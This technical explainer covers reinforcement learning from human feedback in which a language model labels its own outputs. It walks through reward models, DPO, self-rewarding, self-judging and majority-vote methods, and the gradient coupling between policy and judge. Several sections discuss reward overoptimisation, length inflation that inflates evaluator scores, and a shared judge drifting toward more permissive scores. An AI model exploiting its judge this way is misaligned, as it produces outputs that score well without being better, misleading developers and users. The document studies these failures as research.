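# Using a language model as the source of its own preference labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback

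## How preference labels reach the model's parameters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on judgements about which of its outputs are better. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule written in advance that scores what the system does. A chess program can learn from wins and losses, but nobody has a comparable rule for a good summary or a helpful answer, so RLHF takes its objective from people's feedback on outputs (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). The idea goes back to two independent papers of 2011 on "preference-based" reinforcement learning, and the present name dates from about ten years later. Developers of language models usually apply RLHF late in training, after the model has learned to continue text and to imitate good answers.

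People, a second model, or the model being trained can supply the preference judgements. If the model being trained supplies them, each update to it may also change the judgements that drive the next update.

### One pass through the loop

The model being trained is called the *policy*. The symbol $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy answers prompt $x$ with response $y$.

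Each training step starts with a prompt, such as a long Reddit post and a request to summarise it. The policy samples two or more responses, which differ because the sampling is random. A *judge*, which is whatever model produces the verdicts, then compares them. Its parameters are written $\phi$. The *preference label* is the judge's verdict that response $a$ is better than response $b$, given either directly or as a score for each response. The training code converts the label into a reward, a number attached to a response, and the learning algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to make responses with high rewards more probable. The *annotation path* is every step from the sampled response to the number used in the update, including the instructions to the judge and any rescaling of its scores.

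Labelers compare responses because scores out of ten, though they would carry more information, are hard to keep consistent. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried scores first when training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write summaries and to continue stories in a certain style. Two good labelers would often use the ten-point scale differently, and their scores drifted as the policy's outputs changed. The researchers then showed people four responses and asked for the best one, but labelers still often disagreed. On summaries of Reddit posts, two labelers picked the same response 46% of the time, against 25% for random choice, and the researchers themselves agreed with one another about 60% of the time. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that even when a label is accurate, the winning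 answer may be wrong, since the label records only that the alternatives looked worse.

### From comparisons to scores

A comparison is a verdict on a pair, while the learning algorithm usually wants a number for each response. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of $a$ beating $b$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

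$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose $r(a) = 2.0$ and $r(b) = 0.5$. The gap is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$, so the predicted chance that $a$ wins the comparison is about 82%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the gap or the prediction. Because the scores have no natural zero, Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

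Developers use the formula to infer the scores from the recorded verdicts. They train a *reward model*, a neural network $r_\phi$ that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score, by adjusting $\phi$ until the scores make the verdicts probable. The loss for one comparison is $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(\text{winner}) - r_\phi(\text{loser}))$. In the example above, the loss is 0.20 if the labeler chose $a$ and 1.70 if the labeler chose $b$, so an unexpected verdict changes the scores much more than an expected one.

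With a reward model in hand, the policy's objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where the expectation runs over prompts $x$ and over responses $y$ that the policy itself samples. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the policy as it stood before RLHF. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes them than the reference did, and $\beta$ sets the price. Take $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries of news articles. If a response has a score of 2.0 and the policy now produces it twenty times as often as the reference would, the penalty is $0.1 \times \log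 20 \approx 0.3$ and the net reward is 1.7.

When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy with a reward for cheerful prose but no KL penalty, its continuations collapsed into exclamation marks and repeated words. The reward model had learned from ordinary text, so its scores meant little on text so different from it.

In the objective, $\theta$ determines which responses are sampled and also appears in the penalty. It does not appear in $r_\phi$, so updating the policy does not change the score of any given response.

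That separation does not keep the scores accurate. *Reward overoptimisation* occurs when further training raises the judge's score but lowers the true quality of the outputs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using one large reward model in place of people and training smaller reward models on its judgements. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. In their runs, the KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not improve the quality reached at a given distance from the start, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

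*Judge staleness* is a judge's loss of accuracy because the policy produces outputs unlike those the judge learned from. Ziegler and colleagues expected this from any reward model fitted only to samples from the original language model. One remedy is to refit the reward model during training. A judge can become stale even if the policy hasn't learned to exploit a flaw in it, since its judgments of unfamiliar text may simply be unreliable.

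### What the update does with a label

Policy-gradient methods sample responses from the policy, assign each a reward, and raise the probability of those that did better than expected while lowering the rest. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which both Ziegler and Gao used in their experiments, usually gets the expected reward from a second network, and it limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If a judge approves one response in four, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the approved response is 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. Most versions then divide these differences by the spread of the group's rewards. If the judge approves all four, every difference is zero and the prompt adds nothing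 to the update except the penalty. Both algorithms treat the reward as a fixed number and compute gradients through the probability of the response, not through the judge.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the comparison itself and skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result: the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solved for the reward, this gives $r = \beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss in the policy's own probabilities, with $w$ for the winner and $l$ for the loser:

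$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(l)}\right)$$

The label only determines which response is $w$ and which is $l$. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the implied chance of the winner winning is 50%. If training then raises the winner's probability to four times its reference value and halves the loser's, the implied chance with $\beta = 0.1$ is still only about 55%, so the pair continues to affect the parameters almost as strongly as it did at the start.

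The policy in DPO contains an implicit reward, but in the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, people label a batch of response pairs before training and those labels stay fixed. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", could be misread as saying that the policy chooses the labels. *DeDPO* (2026), which concerns image generators, does consider using the policy's own reward margin to produce synthetic labels, as an alternative to labels from a separate vision-language model that are fixed before training. The loss has the same form in both cases. Dropping the reward model does not eliminate overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, for DPO and its relatives.

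### Where the labels come from

People are the original source of preference labels, and the more expensive one. Lambert estimates that using human data well costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and describes a smaller contract of about $500,000 that delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. Weekly delivery is far too slow for scoring every response in the training loop. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 human labels for a training run of two million sampled responses, or more than thirty responses per label.

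The second source is a separate preference model, which can score as many responses as the training run produces. It is usually a reward model fitted to human comparisons, so people supply its training data but don't label the new responses themselves. It may also learn from comparisons that another language model made using a written rubric. Kaufmann and colleagues value a separate reward model partly because one can test it on its own before training any policy against it.

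The third source is the policy. The network that wrote the responses is then prompted to grade them or pick the better one. Training is called *self-labelling* when the judge is the policy itself or a copy of it. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a policy that writes software and has it compare pairs of its own attempts that passed all the tests, judging which shows better debugging and editing. Every ten training steps, the researchers checked 200 of these verdicts against those of Kimi K2.5, an outside model. Agreement, measured by macro F1 (an average over the possible verdicts, with 1 for perfect agreement), was generally between 0.6 and 0.7 and fell somewhat late in training. Random guessing between two options would score about 0.5. The paper calls the agreement substantial, which seems generous, though the models did continue to improve on their tasks.

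In conventional RLHF, a separate reward model scores the policy's outputs, so the policy does not label its own. Early pipelines are easy to misread on this point because the two networks often started from the same language model. In the work of Ziegler and colleagues, the reward model was a copy of the policy's starting model with a new final layer that output a score. After that, the two networks had separate weights and were trained separately. Rafailov and colleagues describe the standard pipeline in the same way, with $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $\phi$ for the reward model's.

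Ziegler and colleagues tried to merge the policy and the reward model into a single network with two outputs. They hoped this would save computation, and that a reward model trained alongside the policy might stay strong enough to resist exploitation. They gave up after several attempts. The policy had two million samples but the reward model had only 60,000 labels, and keeping it accurate took so many passes over those labels that it overfitted. This is weak evidence against self-labelling as now practised, because a model that judges by following a prompt has no such output layer to fit. But it does show that the separate reward model was a deliberate choice. Self-labelling methods came later and form a separate family, for which *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, by Yuan and colleagues (2024), is a common point of reference. A set-up can be "conventional" only within that family.

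This family of methods has no settled name. The judge is sometimes called a "preference generator", but the term is not standard. Papers also use "self-rewarding", "self-judging" and "self-verification", but these terms do not reliably show whose weights produce the labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) calls its baseline self-judging, but the judge is a frozen copy of the starting model. It answers whether a response is correct and gives 1 for "Yes" and 0 for anything else. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), the policy learns to check its own answers, but the correctness labels come from a rule-based program that compares answers with a reference solution. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which has "self-verified" in its subtitle, addresses tasks that have no exact check and need a learned one instead. *A Cross-Scenario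 Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) groups such methods under "self-derived verification" and argues that their reliability depends on how independent the verifier is of the policy.

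## Four ways a model can label its own outputs

Self-labelling methods differ in what the model computes to produce a label. It can write out a grade, name the better of two responses in a single token, assign a probability to a response, or answer the same question several times so that a program can count the answers. The methods also differ in which version of the weights they use for labelling. A *shared judge* runs on the policy's current weights, so every update changes it. A *frozen judge* keeps its weights fixed while the policy trains, even if it began as a copy of the policy. Many methods use a frozen copy and *refresh* it from time to time by replacing its weights with newer ones.

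### Prompted judging

A model that follows instructions can be prompted to grade its own responses. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a training loop on this idea with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. Their judging prompt contains a user's request, one response and five criteria. The response earns one point each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being clear and well organised, and showing expert quality tailored to the user. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words, then gives the total.

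The model needed some training before it could do this well. The researchers fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and on 1,630 examples of grading. People didn't write the gradings. An earlier fine-tuned version of the model produced them, and the researchers kept those whose scores put the responses in the same order as human annotators had. The result is the first model in the series, $M_1$. A round of self-labelling then runs as follows:

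1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the human examples.
2. $M_1$ samples four responses to each prompt.
3. $M_1$ grades each response three times, and the code averages the three totals, because the scores vary from one attempt to the next.
4. The response with the highest average becomes the winner and the one with the lowest becomes the loser. If the two averages are equal, the code drops the pair.
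5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, which gives $M_2$.

Suppose the four averages are 4.33, 3.67, 3.67 and 2.67. The responses with 4.33 and 2.67 form the pair, and the middle two are left out. DPO receives only the order, so it would give the same weight to a pair with averages of 4.33 and 4.00.

$M_2$ then labels the data that produces $M_3$. The paper's "three iterations" are therefore one round of supervised training and two rounds of DPO, with 3,964 pairs in the first DPO round and 6,942 in the second. All the labels for a round exist before its DPO training starts, so the judge changes only between rounds. The loop also used an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, which compared outputs on 253 validation prompts every 200 steps to determine when training should stop.

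On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate was 9.94% for $M_1$, 15.38% for $M_2$ and 20.44% for $M_3$. More unusually, the model also became better at judging. On held-out data, its scores put two responses in the same order as human annotators 78.7% of the time for $M_1$, 80.4% for $M_2$ and 81.7% for $M_3$. The self-labelled rounds contained no grading examples, so Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model's judging improved because it became better at following instructions in general. But this three-point gain is small next to the earlier gain from training on gradings checked against human rankings, which raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

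The responses also became much longer, with the average length rising from 1,092 for $M_1$ to 2,552 for $M_3$. Automatic evaluators tend to favour long answers, so some of the improvement in win rate may be spurious. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, human raters also preferred the later models by growing margins, though the raters were the researchers themselves. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the procedure on the much smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct. Over three DPO rounds, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, but the length-corrected win rate rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%, so length accounts for nearly all of the apparent gain on that model.

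The wording of the judging prompt also matters a great deal. Yuan and colleagues tried another five-point prompt, which described the scores as levels of quality to choose from instead of points to add up. With the same fine-tuned model, agreement with the human order was 26.6%, against 65.1% for the additive prompt, a much larger difference than two rounds of training made. The 26.6% is worse than random guessing, presumably because the weaker prompt gave many responses the same score, and a tie cannot match a human ranking.

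Prompted judging can also run inside a reinforcement learning loop. *AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about sound recordings. For each question, the policy samples eight responses, each with its reasoning, and a copy of the policy compares them in pairs, with the recording as input. A win counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and a response's reward is its average over the other seven, so four wins, two ties and one loss give $5/7 \approx 0.71$. The training code adds this to a separate reward for a correct final answer. Every 200 steps, the current policy replaces the copy unless it is less accurate than the copy on a batch of training questions. Fan and colleagues chose this schedule because a judge that changes at every step could score the same reasoning inconsistently, which could make training unstable.

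### Training the network to name a winner

Written gradings are slow to produce. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reduces the judgment to a single token. Its method, SELF-JUDGE, first trains the model on two kinds of supervised example from the same human preference data. In one, the model sees a prompt and learns to write the response that people preferred. In the other, it sees the prompt with both responses, labelled A and B, and learns to output the letter of the preferred one. The paper uses Llama 2 7B and trains the same weights on both tasks.

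The method then makes two copies of the trained model. One is the policy, which keeps learning, and the other stays frozen and serves as both the judge and the reference model that DPO already requires. At each step the policy samples two responses, the frozen copy picks the better one, and DPO updates the policy on that pair. Because judging requires no extra network, the weights take up as much memory as in ordinary DPO.

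Models often favour whichever response comes first, so the judge scores each pair in both orders, and the two probabilities are averaged. Suppose the judge gives response $a$ a 70% chance of being better when $a$ comes first, but only 45% when $a$ comes second. The average is 57.5%, so $a$ wins, whereas $b$ would have won if only the second order had been used.

On held-out human comparisons, the judge picked the preferred response 67.8% of the time, slightly more often than a conventional reward model built on the same base (66.1%). SELF-JUDGE then won 44.9% of AlpacaEval comparisons against an older OpenAI model, while DPO on the fixed human labels won 35.1% and conventional RLHF 33.5%. Learning to judge lowered the model's starting win rate to 20.3%, compared with 24.8% for a model that had only learned to write responses. Yuan and colleagues had found no such drop with their 70B model.

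Lee and colleagues also compared two judges. The final win rate was 44.9% with the frozen copy and 42.4% when the current policy judged its own pairs. They conclude that a static judge has benefits and that a changing one is still usable. The gap is weak evidence, though, because with 805 questions each figure has a standard error of almost two points. The frozen judge also gave the better result on a second benchmark, MT-Bench, with 4.80 against 4.67 on a ten-point scale.

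Using recent samples had a larger effect. SELF-JUDGE is *on-policy*, meaning the responses in each update come from the policy's current weights. When Lee and colleagues kept the same judge but took all the responses from the starting model, the win rate fell to 32.0%. The samples and the judge can be refreshed on different schedules. Yuan and colleagues refresh both once a round, whereas SELF-JUDGE refreshes its samples continuously and keeps its judge fixed.

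The form of the label matters too. The judge's probability of "A" is already a number, so it can be used as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues tried this with PPO and got win rates between 26% and 30%, below the 33.5% that PPO reached with a conventional reward model. A probability of 0.9 that $a$ beats $b$ is a poor measure of how good $a$ is, and the judge had learned only to rank outputs correctly.

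In a further experiment, the training examples included the principle to apply, such as honesty or helpfulness, and a written reason for the verdict. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 80.5% to 84.0%. The model writes the reason after the verdict letter, so it could not have used that reason to reach the verdict, and the benefit must come from training. GPT-4 rather than people supplied the labels, so the figures measure agreement with GPT-4.

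### The policy's own probabilities

A language model already assigns a probability to every response, so it can provide a score without a judging prompt. The simplest such score is the log-likelihood, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the response's tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ given the prompt $x$:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

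Each term is zero or negative, so long responses tend to score lower. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give a total of $-13.9$, while forty tokens with a probability of 0.6 each give $-20.4$, even though each token was more probable. Dividing by the number of tokens gives $-0.69$ and $-0.51$, which reverses the order. Even with this correction, the log-likelihood measures how typical a response is of the model, and a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer. Using it as a reward makes already probable responses more probable.

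A model can also score its outputs with the implicit reward from the DPO loss, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The ratio measures how much more probable training has made a response. Suppose response $a$ has a log-likelihood of $-40$ under the policy and $-45$ under the reference, while $b$ has $-30$ and $-31$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and 0.1, which gives a 60% chance that $a$ is better. Scoring by log-likelihood under the policy alone would overwhelmingly favour $b$.

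To label a new pair, the training code runs both responses through the current policy and the frozen reference, computes a reward for each, and picks the response with the higher reward as the winner. The policy must already differ from the reference in some useful way, because if the two are identical, every response scores zero. The new labels therefore reflect the policy's earlier training, and on pairs from that training they mostly repeat the old labels.

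A network trained with DPO thus has two ways to judge outputs. It can respond to a judging prompt, or its preferences can be computed from its probabilities. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the two methods agree by training Mistral-7B with the procedure of Yuan and colleagues. After each of three rounds, they measured how often the methods picked different winners. The rates were 49.5%, 50.3% and 52.5% on newly generated pairs, and 50.0%, 48.6% and 48.3% on pairs from the previous round's training data, all close to the 50% expected if both methods chose at random.

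Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations. The labels in earlier rounds may have been wrong, so that the implicit judge learned errors the prompted judge no longer makes. Or the prompted judge may have failed to improve, since DPO doesn't train it directly. Simple arithmetic supports the second explanation. If two judges are right with probabilities $p$ and $q$ and their errors are independent, they agree with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. If each is right 80% of the time, they disagree on 32% of pairs. If one is right only half the time, they disagree on 50% of pairs, however accurate the other is. On RewardBench, a test set of response pairs with known winners, the prompted judge in Mistral-7B was right about 50% of the time. The finding may therefore mainly show that this model was too weak to judge by prompt. It doesn't establish that the two judges would disagree as often in a larger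 model.

The method that Zhou and colleagues built on the finding, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), trains the two judges to agree. In each round, the policy writes responses to 4,000 prompts, and the code picks two at random for each prompt without labelling them. At every training step, both judges estimate the chance that one response beats the other. Call the implicit judge's estimate $P$ and the prompted judge's $Q$. The prompted estimate is the probability of the token that names the response, averaged over two wordings of the prompt and both orders. The consistency loss is

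$$\mathbb{1}[P > \tau]\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, \bar P) + H(Q)\big) + \mathbb{1}[Q > \tau]\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \bar Q) + H(P)\big)$$

The bar marks an estimate that the update treats as a fixed target. $H$ is entropy, which measures indecision and is highest at 50–50. The bracket $\mathbb{1}[P > \tau]$ is 1 if $P$ gives either response a probability above the threshold $\tau = 0.7$, and 0 otherwise, so only a confident judge trains the other. The total loss adds the usual DPO loss only for pairs on which both judges pick the same winner.

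Suppose the implicit judge gives $a$ an 80% chance and the prompted judge gives it 55%. Only the implicit judge passes the threshold, so the loss changes the prompted judge. The divergence and the entropy add up to $-\sum Q \log \bar P$, which is 0.85 when $Q$ gives $a$ a 55% chance, 0.50 at 80% and 0.22 at 100%. The loss therefore pushes the prompted judge past 80%, all the way to 100%. This trains the prompted judge efficiently if the implicit judge was right, but if the implicit judge was wrong, both judges end up making the same error and the pair looks consistent.

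SCIR raised Mistral-7B's length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 10.8% to 24.9% over three rounds. The score reached only 10.7% with labels from the prompted judge alone, 14.2% with labels from the implicit judge alone, and 15.9% with labels from a strong separate reward model. Pairs on which both judges agreed also had more accurate labels than either judge produced alone. But SCIR differs from the alternatives in several ways, including labeling with the newest weights at every step and penalizing length. The consistency loss, which trains the judges to agree, helped, but most of the last round's gain did not depend on it. When Zhou and colleagues repeated that round without the loss, the score still rose from 18.5% to 22.7%, compared with 24.9% with it.

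### Agreement among samples

The last design uses a vote among the policy's own answers instead of a judge. The policy answers the same question several times, a program extracts the final answer from each response, and the most common answer counts as correct. Responses that give this answer receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these rewards and others based on the model's certainty. Both kinds come from the policy's own distribution over responses rather than from an outside check.

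Suppose a model samples eight responses to a mathematics problem, and five answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 9. The majority vote selects 12, so those five responses get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. GRPO subtracts the average, 0.625, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.484. This gives the responses that answer 12 an advantage of $+0.77$ and the others $-1.29$, so the update makes the model more likely to answer 12.

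If the correct answer is 15, a checker with access to the solution would give the two correct responses $+1.73$ and the other six $-0.58$. The vote instead pushes the correct responses down harder than it pushes the wrong ones up. The calculation is the same whether the vote picks the right answer or a wrong one.

Whether a vote helps depends on how often the policy is right. With two possible answers and nine samples per question, the majority is right 73% of the time if the policy is right 60% of the time, but only 27% of the time if the policy is right 40% of the time. Voting therefore gives better labels than a single sample on questions the policy usually gets right, and worse labels on those it usually gets wrong. Each update also makes the winning answer more likely to win the next vote, so training can collapse onto a wrong answer over many updates.

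Majority voting also needs answers that a program can match, such as the final number in eight solutions to an equation, so it doesn't work for essays. A response's label also depends on the others in its group, so the same solution can win in one group of eight and lose in another. Because the votes come from the model being trained, each new batch is in effect judged by an updated model. Majority voting uses no independent evidence, and Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more exposed to correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on such evidence.

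### What laboratories report

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has described using a model's own judgements since its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company used DeepSeek-V3 with voting to provide "self-feedback on open-ended questions". The votes are on verdicts about a response, unlike the votes on answers in the mathematics example. On RewardBench, DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0% with single verdicts and 89.6% with a majority vote over six verdicts. The best GPT-4o version in the comparison scored 86.7%.

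Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) gives a fuller account. For mathematics, coding and similar tasks, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with rewards based on a program's checks of its outputs. For creative writing and open-ended questions, it used a "self-critique rubric reward". The model first learned to judge responses from a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, the K2 "actor" wrote responses and the K2 "critic" ranked them by comparing pairs against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. Some rubrics stated general values for the assistant, some targeted known ways of gaming the reward, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request.

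Moonshot continuously updates the critic during the run on the policy's responses to checkable tasks, so that evidence from these tasks can inform its judgements of tasks without exact answers. In its description of the method, Moonshot refers to the actor and the critic separately but does not specify whether they use the same weights. In its announcement of the model, Kimi describes a mechanism in which "the model acts as its own critic", which is consistent with either arrangement.

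*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a frontier-scale system with what this report calls a shared judge. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs a single score, with a generative reward model, which writes out an evaluation with the help of rubrics. "The actor network natively functions as" this reward model, and reinforcement learning trains its judging and answering jointly. The larger of the two V4 models has 1.6 trillion parameters.

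DeepSeek says the design makes scoring robust and requires only a small, diverse set of human annotations, but its account gives no measurements of either benefit. The joint training takes place at an intermediate stage, where DeepSeek trains separate specialist models with reinforcement learning. It then trains the final model to imitate more than ten of these specialists. The final model's weights therefore come from imitation rather than directly from self-graded training.

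Other developers kept the judge separate. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes the training of Compass, a model with hundreds of billions of parameters from the online retailer Shopee. Its judge is a generative reward model built on a different network with 8 billion parameters, though the developers call the mechanism "self-judging". The judge compares the policy's answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 if the policy's answer is at least as good and 0 if it is worse.

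The table lists the designs by what they output and by how the weights behind the label change during training.

| Design | Label form | Judge weights | Refresh interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written grade, Yuan and colleagues | Average score out of 5, reduced to a best and worst response | Policy as it stood before the DPO round | Every round |
| Prompted comparison, Fan and colleagues | Win, tie or loss, averaged over a group of eight | Frozen copy of the policy | Every 200 steps, if accuracy has not fallen |
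| One-token verdict, Lee and colleagues (default) | Winner of a pair | Frozen copy of the starting policy | None during the run |
| One-token verdict, Lee and colleagues (variant) | Winner of a pair | Current policy | Every update |
| Implicit reward alone, Zhou and colleagues | Winner of a pair, from probability ratios | Policy as it stood before the DPO round, with a reference model | Every round |
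| Two judges in agreement, Zhou and colleagues | Winner of a pair, if both judges pick it | Current policy, with a reference model | Every update |
| Majority vote | 1 or 0 for each response | Policy that sampled the responses | Every batch |
| Rubric critic, *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | Ranking from pairwise comparisons | K2 critic | Continuous updates on checkable tasks |
| Generative reward model, *DeepSeek-V4* | Rubric-guided evaluation | The policy's own network | Joint training with the policy |

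## Why one update changes both the answers and the labels

Self-labelling designs differ in how soon an update to the policy also changes the judge. The timing matters because, if the same weights are used to write and grade an answer, an update that makes the answer more likely may also change its grade. A little calculus shows where this coupling comes from and why the usual way of computing updates doesn't remove it.

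### With a separate judge, only the answers move

Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the average reward. For a single prompt, that average is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r_\phi(y)$$

where the sum runs over every possible response $y$. The gradient $\nabla J$ lists the slope of $J$ with respect to each parameter, and a training step moves the parameters in that direction. If the judge has its own weights $\phi$, changing $\theta$ leaves every score $r_\phi(y)$ as it was, so only the probabilities contribute to the slope. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient is an average over the policy's own samples:

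$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

*iGRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, derives the update in this form in an appendix. Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$ makes $y$ more likely, and the reward determines how far the update moves them.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as an estimate of the average reward, doesn't change the average gradient if the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled response. Probabilities add up to 1, so the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is zero, and multiplying it by a constant still gives zero. A judge that scored every response 0.1 higher would therefore produce the same average update.

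### With a shared judge, the scores have a slope too

Now let the judge use the policy's weights, so that $\phi = \theta$. Both factors in $\pi_\theta(y)\, r_\theta(y)$ depend on $\theta$, and the product rule gives

$$\nabla J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{policy term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla r_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{judge term}}$$

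The policy term is the same update as before, which favours responses with high scores. The judge term raises the scores of whatever responses the policy already gives. It doesn't compare responses, so adding 0.1 to every score would increase $J$ by 0.1 without improving any answer. The measured reward can therefore rise through better answers or through a more permissive judge. *Soft-SVeRL*, where the policy answers yes-or-no questions about its own responses, calls this problem "gradient coupling".

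The judge term can be useful if the reward depends on known answers. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both terms to train a model that grades text. The model writes out its reasoning, and its grade $\hat y$ is the average of the digits 0 to 9, weighted by the probability it gives each one. The main part of the reward is $-(\hat y - y^*)^2$, where $y^*$ is the correct grade. Its gradient is $-2(\hat y - y^*)\nabla \hat y$. If the correct grade is 5 and the model predicts 3.8, the multiplier on $\nabla \hat y$ is $+2.4$ and the update raises the prediction. If the model predicts 5.6, the multiplier is $-1.2$ and the update lowers it.

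Training the model Qwen3-32B with both terms raised the correlation between predicted and correct grades 8.4 points above the result from supervised fine-tuning. This shows that training with both terms can work, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of the judge term, because the two methods also differ in whether the model explores its own reasoning.

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) derive the same two terms for a model that must answer a question from its own written reasoning, without seeing the question again. The reward measures how probable the known answer is given that reasoning, compared with a frozen baseline. The same network writes the reasoning and assigns the probability, so the researchers include both terms with equal weight. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 19.6% to 57.1%.

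Their code also standardises the rewards within each batch. Standardised rewards always add up to zero, so differentiating through the batch average and spread would cancel the judge term. The term has an effect only if the code treats those statistics as constants.

In both projects, the judge term trains the model towards a known answer. In self-labelling there may be no known answer, and the term then trains the model to give higher scores to good and bad responses alike.

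Many self-labelling methods never compute the judge term, because the judge gives its verdict as sampled text, which has no gradient. Training code could still include the term by using the probability of "Yes", whose gradient has the same form as the policy gradient, with the judge's verdict in place of the response. This would reinforce the tokens of favourable verdicts. *Soft-SVeRL* uses a term of this kind with a minus sign, which makes "Yes" less likely on selected checklist items from responses that did not pass the whole checklist.

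### Stopping the gradient doesn't stop the coupling

A *stop-gradient*, which treats a computed value as a constant during differentiation, can also remove the judge term. PPO and GRPO already treat rewards this way. Without the judge term, no part of the update is designed to raise the scores.

The scores change anyway, because the judge reads the parameters that the policy term has just changed. If $d$ is the change in the parameters, the new score of a fixed response is approximately

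$$r_{\theta + d}(y) \approx r_\theta(y) + \nabla r_\theta(y) \cdot d$$

The dot product multiplies each parameter's change by the slope of the score with respect to that parameter and adds the results. The stop-gradient removes $\nabla r$ from the calculation of $d$, but it doesn't make $\nabla r$ zero.

The grade of $y$ goes up if the dot product is positive, meaning that the changes that make well-scored answers more likely also raise the score of $y$, and goes down if it is negative. In a network with billions of parameters, the dot product may also be close to zero, in which case the grade barely changes. The algebra shows that a shared judge can change at every step, but how much it changes has to be measured.

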